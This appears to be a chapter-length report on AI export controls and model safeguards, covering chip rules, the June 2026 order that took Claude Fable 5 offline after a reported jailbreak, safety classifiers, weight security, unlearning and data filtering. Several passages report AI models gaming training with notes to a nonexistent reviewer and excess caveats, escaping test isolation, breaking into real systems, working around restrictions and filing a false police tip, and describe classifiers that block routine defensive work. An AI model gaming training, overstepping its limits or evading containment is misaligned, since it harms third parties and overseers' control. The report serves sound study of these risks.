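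In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for link speed and required a licence for any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more. It also limited performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A chip now needed a licence for China if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next Chinese chip, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9.

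The score ignores memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a model. To produce each word or part of a word for a single user, a chip typically must read the whole model from memory. An H100 can read a 70-gigabyte model about 48 times a second, and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them. As with the 40-bit limit on encryption, sellers knew exactly how good a product they could export, and Nvidia improved features the limits didn't cover.

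### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered the weights of some AI models. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a loss of about $4.5 billion on chips it could no longer sell. In May the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In July it said it would grant the H20 licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

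President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the US government received 25% of the sales. The H200's processing score is 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the 2022 limit. Under a rule issued in January 2026, officials would consider licence applications case by case, a US laboratory would test the chips, and China could receive no more than half the volume that American customers bought.

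Few H200s reached China at first, because the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying them. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That month China was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

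The technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though the United States still allowed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

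Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, and the rule of November 19, 2026 is meant to limit this. Data centres need a licence to serve Chinese customers above a threshold, which Morrison Foerster put at 12 million points of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting its Chinese customers between them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

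Exporters also now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considered these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying that the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). At the time, Nvidia still had permission to sell China the H200, but not its newer, faster chips.

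### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s, they had as much processing power as about 940,000 H20s, close to the number that Nvidia reportedly sold to China legally that year. At the low end of the range, smuggling would have added little processing power compared with those legal sales.

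The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

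Megaspeed denies diverting any chips. It said in a December 2025 statement that American and Malaysian officials and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Other evidence comes from Chinese procurement records, which show that blacklisted universities obtained Nvidia chips, according to Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026). Senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and Megaspeed on December 3, 2026 (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

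Opponents of the export controls see smuggling as a sign that the controls don't work. Supporters reply that Chinese companies would not pay smugglers if they could get enough good chips at home. Both may be right, since controls can fail to stop some smuggling and still make chips scarcer and more expensive.

The best-known Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. The Ascend 910C, which Huawei began shipping in volume in 2025, reportedly has about four-fifths of the H100's processing score. Huawei's bigger problem has been making enough chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. For earlier production, Huawei reportedly obtained around two million of the main components from TSMC through another company, which concealed that Huawei was the real customer. If so, some of China's "domestic" chips relied on components obtained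 by getting around the export controls.

James reported that by August 2026 Chinese-made chips had taken over China's market, partly because the American and Chinese governments had between them kept most of Nvidia's chips out. The shift therefore doesn't show that Huawei's chips are as good as Nvidia's. Huang argues that American restrictions give Huawei a protected market to grow in. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the United States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) sets out both positions. Each man's company would benefit from the policy he favours, because Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

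William Reinsch, who ran American export controls in the 1990s, thinks supporters and opponents of strict controls are both wrong. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he wrote that strict controls on products such as night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption had encouraged foreign competitors. But he warned that chips sold freely around the world would end up in China and Russia, and that such leaks matter more now that America has a capable rival.

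The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI developers, since their government has had to ease a shortage of computing power for training AI models. But the United States has changed its policy too often to get the full benefit. China had years of warning to invest in its own chips, and meanwhile it could import H800s, H20s and some H200s.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for cyber defence. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw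 risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way to bypass one of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of the report. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models online.

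Lutnick had tried to secure the models by keeping them from foreigners, but the result was a temporary rollback that affected Americans too.

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company had not taken the concern seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that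 the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

The two sides also disagreed about what the bypass could do. Fox Business reported officials' claim that it opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and said it had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over such a finding, nearly all new releases would stop.

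Anthropic later tested weaker models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

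Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others agreed with it. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* described the abilities in the report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. If the result is right, the order did not keep these abilities from foreign spies, who could already get them from other models, including a Chinese one that anyone can download.

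The government still had a reasonable argument. Officials had to judge on a Friday afternoon whether a small gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one, in a model that was better at hacking than nearly all human experts. That worry remains even though a weaker model could repeat the demonstration. But it justified a short pause while experts examined the bypass, and it didn't depend on users' nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same method.

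Some people also questioned the government's motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. Security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

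On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

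Woodward and Rogoyski note that users abroad, including government bodies in allied countries, had lost the models without warning and with no claim for compensation. They recommend that America's allies negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a backup. Europe built Galileo for a similar reason, to avoid depending on America's GPS, but few countries could afford to build a leading AI model of their own.

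### Whether access is an export

The order's legality depended on whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Canada types a question into Fable. American law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

The clearest case is the model's weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. But the weights stay on the company's servers when customers use the model. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would mostly affect foreign employees who work with them directly, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

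The precedents favoured Anthropic in the case of ordinary users. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

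Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might argue that it is. One possible argument relies on distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough access lets foreigners copy a model's abilities, perhaps access amounts to releasing the technology. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The possibility of slow, laborious copying has not been enough to make something a release.

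A better argument is that the model's answers, which the user plainly receives, may be controlled technology. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. However, Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole, and most of their answers have nothing to do with hacking. The letter also did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help anyone make.

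The letter's legal basis had other weaknesses. One of the regulations it cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. The letter also relied on the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, which the 2018 act grants over technologies that officials have identified through the process with the three factors and public comment. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed that process, and whether other available models had the same abilities.

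Kessler told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never this broadly. The letters are designed for speed, which a government would need in a real emergency. But under the three factors, officials would have had to ask whether foreigners could get the same help from Kimi K2.7.

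Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court settled the dispute, but judging by the published arguments, the company would probably have had a good chance of winning.

The November rule on data centres avoids most of this problem by applying the licence to the sale of the chips, so officials do not have to show that renting out a chip is an export. It also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

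### Blocking requests with safety classifiers

Fable came back because Anthropic had improved one of its safety classifiers. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check the requests sent to a model and its answers, and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic also trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate.

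A classifier has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. A programmer who wants to find a flaw in order to fix it may ask the same question as a criminal who wants to exploit it. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin also helps against jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards), because a weak jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, which do little harm.

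Some invented numbers show what a wider margin costs. Suppose users send a million coding requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of dangerous requests blocked | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 3% |
| Dangerous requests that get through | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 | 29,970 |

The wide margin stops 40 more dangerous requests but also blocks about 25,000 more harmless ones, or more than 600 for each dangerous request it stops. The ratio is high because nearly everyone who asks for help with code has a good reason.

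Anthropic gave Fable a much wider safety margin than any earlier model, and security professionals complained that it blocked routine defensive work. Anthropic said the new classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company has not published how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

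Blocking 99% of attempts gives less protection against somebody who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Still, the classifier works much better if the company also notices the blocked attempts and closes the account.

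When the classifier blocks a request, Fable tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. This small rollback, which applies to one request at a time, makes the classifier's mistakes less disruptive, because a programmer whose harmless request is blocked still gets an answer from a fairly good model. It also keeps Fable's greater abilities from attackers. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so a user whose request Fable now blocks may get much the same help from the older model, unless its own safeguards block it too. The change probably did more to satisfy the government than to make that kind of help harder to get.

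Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is similar to the foreign availability test in export controls. A jailbreak that gives people only what a weaker model already offers would score low, as Amazon's presumably would have. Governments may reasonably want someone other than the developers to do the scoring.

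The scale would be voluntary, like the arrangement for testing new models that President Trump set up by executive order on June 2. Under that arrangement, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. In CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who held a senior export control post under President George W. Bush, criticised this way of making policy. He said BIS had stopped Fable but was letting powerful chips go to China "in exchange for a cut of the take".

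### China's draft controls and the open-weight gap

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft therefore does not treat such access as an export, a point on which American lawyers disagreed in June.

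Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would have a simpler licensing procedure. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

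Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so how strictly China applies the rules to those models matters to everyone else. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's servers, as the United States did with Fable, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The value of restricting a closed American model therefore depends on how soon a comparable open-weight one appears.

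Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap was six to seven months in cybersecurity, the ability that worried officials in June.

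British and American government testers looked at the gap in more detail in July, using the earlier Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 41 real flaws in a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 did better against a simulated company network with weak defences, breaking all the way through in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have found the gap smaller or even reversed. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

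If these estimates hold, keeping a new closed model from foreigners denies them its cyber abilities for about half a year and its general abilities for about three months. Half a year could be very useful if software companies spend it using the restricted model to find and fix flaws in their software. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the most advanced AI from spreading. These estimates support that claim, though they also suggest that controls can delay the spread. The delay could grow if China stopped letting its companies release their best models, but the current draft would make those releases easier to license than other AI exports.

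## 2023 to 2026: protecting, removing or never training an AI model's dangerous abilities

The export order of June 2026, and the improved safety classifier that helped to end it, were meant to control who could use Fable's abilities, and left the abilities themselves intact. Developers can also act on the model itself. They can secure it by guarding its weights against theft, roll back a dangerous ability by training the model to lose it, or avoid building the ability by keeping the relevant material out of the training data.

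### What a thief gets

Most safeguards on a closed model work only while it runs on its developer's computers. The classifiers are separate programs, and the company can close a suspicious customer's account or switch the model off for everyone. A thief who copies the weights avoids these safeguards. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests comes with the weights, but the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing.

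Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids the cost of training it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and parts of words it reads and writes.

RAND's team interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing the building by force. They then defined five levels of security, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it:

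| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
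| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

Adding layers of security greatly reduces an attacker's chance of success if the layers are independent. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two is 9%, through four about 0.8%, and through eight less than 0.01%. Real layers are rarely that independent, since a bribed engineer may already have access that bypasses several. Strong security in one place also doesn't make up for weak security in another. A well-guarded network is of little use if somebody has left a spare copy of the model's weights on an ordinary server.

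The size of the weights helps the defender. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out only 10 megabits a second, copying it takes more than 18 days, during which somebody may notice. Text answers need far less capacity. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others said they would not work and would get in the way of customers. The experts also disagreed about the top levels. Some thought level 3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top state operation.

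RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. A first draft of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026.

### How secure the companies are

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributed the rating to two unnamed people and reported Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using chains of previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections, and said that no leading developer could stop them. The rating is therefore probably about right, and companies that warn that their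 models are useful for cyberattacks cannot reliably prevent a determined government from stealing them.

Reaching level 4 would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, according to Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, noted that these steps could slow work on new models. Anthropic's policy recommends level 4 for the whole industry, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. However, the public goals in Anthropic's own security roadmap are "not hard commitments".

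That reluctance is understandable, since a company's rivals might not slow down with it. It is also a good argument for regulation, because most of the people harmed by a stolen model would be outside the company. Anne Neuberger, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the government should require the companies to do much more.

AI companies have made some progress on security without being forced to. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April, and its product teams paused most new features. It also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from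 US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies have also hired people from US intelligence to help them resist foreign spies.

AI labs are still far from securing their models' weights. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, according to Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. Taking over an employee's account doesn't give direct access to the weights, but a state's hackers could spend months working their way from one to the other.

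RAND's levels describe human attackers, but developers now also have to guard against their own models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Even if a model's weights were perfectly guarded, others could still copy its abilities, for example by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that Chinese companies were doing this with American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

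A thief can also steal the know-how for training a model. Weights are a single digital object that a company can lock up, whereas training methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that a spy can pick up some of these methods from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A trick that fits in a few lines of code is much easier to steal than bomb design, which took designers years beside experienced colleagues to learn. The thief still needs the chips to use the trick.

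### Letting only some people in

Developers can also reduce the danger by giving a model to fewer people. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In later limited releases, companies have mostly kept the weights and let customers use the model on the company's servers.

In March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Claude Mythos Preview made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. In April, Anthropic limited access to the model to a few dozen organisations that make or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The half-year or so before open-weight models catch up in cybersecurity is probably too short to fix all the old equipment that is rarely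 updated.

A limited release also depends on how carefully the company and its suppliers control access. Contractors used Mythos Preview without permission, though nobody took the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in a larger lapse, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms used by people paid to rate AI models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. If one in 10,000 of them had meant harm, five such people would have had access to a model without these classifiers.

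The strictest way to limit a model's release is not to release it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, so this decision was not necessarily restraint (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Someone could also still steal an unreleased model's weights.

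### Making a model forget

Unlearning is an attempt to roll back one ability while keeping the rest. The developer starts with a trained model and two collections of text, one covering what the model should forget and the other covering what it should keep. In the simplest version, further training adjusts the weights to minimise

E(keep) − λ × E(forget)

where E is the model's error in predicting each collection. Minimising this makes the model worse at the dangerous material and holds it steady on everything else. The number λ sets the balance: a higher value removes more but does more damage to neighbouring knowledge. Other methods scramble the model's internal processing whenever the dangerous subject comes up.

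Removal is hard to confirm because a model can stop giving an answer while still retaining the information. Researchers check for this by training the model a little more, then asking about facts that were supposed to have been removed and that the extra training did not contain. If the model now answers correctly, the facts were still in its weights.

Removed abilities usually come back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88% of what leading methods had removed could be recovered. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods at first cut the model's accuracy on the removed material to below 40%, where guessing would have scored about 35%. Accuracy rose to above 45% after one round of further training on similar material and to around 50%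 after five, roughly tripling the model's margin over guessing.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested a leading method called circuit breaking on a model with 6.9 billion weights. The protection worked well at first but wore off quickly when they trained the model further, even on text that had nothing to do with biology. Honest users often adapt a model to their own documents, so they could remove the protection without knowing it.

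A survey of the field, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concludes that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. It also describes how, after unlearning, words from the forgotten material can trigger bad answers to harmless questions. For example, a medical student who mentions a virus from that material might get a nonsensical answer.

Newer methods do better in their developers' own tests. The method in *Reliable Unlearning* kept accuracy below 40% through all five rounds. In *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026), researchers made models unlearn a tenth of a dataset, then retrained them on a random tenth of the unlearned data. Changing how the unlearning step updates the weights reduced the amount that came back, with every unlearning method they tried. The best combination stayed close to a model never trained on the unlearned data.

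This is progress, but the retraining in these tests was fairly light, and a determined attacker would do more. For now, it is safer to assume that unlearning only makes a dangerous ability harder to reach. A company that relies on it should test the model again after every later round of training.

### Restoring an older copy, and going offline

Developers have a much more reliable way to roll back a model if they notice a problem early, because they save copies as they train. In February 2026 Anthropic saw that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to score well on honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy from before the behaviour appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed, losing three days of training. Unlike unlearning, going back to an earlier copy leaves nothing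 hidden in the weights, but if the problem had begun in the first weeks of training, Anthropic would have had to give up almost everything the model had learned since.

A developer can also restrict what a model has access to instead of changing the model itself. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three hacking tests, because an outside company's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that the targets were simulated. It thinks they may have explained away the signs that the targets were real. In August it asked everyone who tests its unreleased models for hacking ability to keep the models offline by default, check the isolation before each test, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than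 as claims that might be false.

Anthropic went further that autumn, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic took this step even though it called the impact minimal. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, reported that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. At least one incident, a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, happened in July, so the report does not prove that the August rules had failed.

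The suspension was a sensible rollback because it was quick and easy to reverse, and it did not depend on understanding why the model had misbehaved. But customers use Claude on the live web, and tests on an imitation of the web may not show how Claude behaves there, particularly if the model can distinguish the two.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

Data filtering removes dangerous text before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues tried it on biology that could help somebody make a weapon, using a filter with two stages:

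1. A list of suspicious terms, which an AI model had drawn up from about 24,000 scientific documents. A document with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data, as about 92% did.
2. A small classifier that read the remaining documents and judged whether they were really about the dangerous subject or only mentioned, say, a pathogen in passing.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, more than 8% of the total. A milder version used the classifier in the last stage of training, which cut the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%.

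The standard test of risky biology is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they never showed the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, and they showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

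The filtered models also resisted retraining far better than unlearned models. They withstood 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of risky biology text, whereas earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps. This is probably because retraining an unlearned model recovers knowledge it still contains, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

That result has limits. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and a government could use thousands of times as much computing. The questions tested knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one. The model also had only 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, which might be able to infer some of the missing facts from those that remain.

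Filtered models can still use dangerous text that somebody gives them, and this is the best-documented weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped that, but no combination of defences withstood both extra training and supplied text.

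O'Brien and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, since anyone who can find the text could read it without the model. That is true of a fact in an abstract, but it is less convincing for a long technical procedure, because a beginner who has the paper may still need someone to explain it and help when the procedure goes wrong.

The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. The company could keep the dangerous literature in a separate database and connect the model to it only for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers. Everyone else would get a model without that information.

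### Filtering words, and isolating knowledge

Later researchers have tried to keep more of the useful data. In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported on removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens did less damage to other knowledge for the same loss of medical ability. It also worked better as the models grew: the largest did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This partly answers the worry about size, although all their models were much smaller than the leading ones.

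Any filter makes mistakes, and a large model can learn from the few dangerous documents that get through. In December 2025 a team including Anthropic researchers described a training method that isolates dangerous knowledge in one part of the model. They set aside some of the model's weights and let text labelled as dangerous change only those. What the model learned from unlabelled text on the same subject tended to be stored in those weights too. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero to remove the knowledge.

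They tested this by removing knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. The developer could also keep both versions, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else, without training two models. But it would have to guard the complete version like any other dangerous model.

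### Which models, and which abilities

Developers of closed models should put securing first, because they can tighten a classifier or withdraw access the same day, whereas adding a data filter means training a new model. Filtering is still worthwhile in case the model is stolen. Spies would have to teach the model how to make a pathogen more contagious if it had never learned, but they may be able to recover that knowledge with little effort if the model had learned and then unlearned it.

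For an open-weight model, filtering the training data is much better than the other two options. The developer cannot secure weights it has already published, and users can undo unlearning, sometimes by accident. Only filtering has withstood prolonged retraining in published tests. But the developer has to decide on it before training, when nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

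Filtering works for biology because the dangerous knowledge is specialised. Few people need to know how a particular virus became transmissible through the air, and the papers that explain it use distinctive words that a filter can detect. A model trained without those papers can still write good code or pass a college biology exam.

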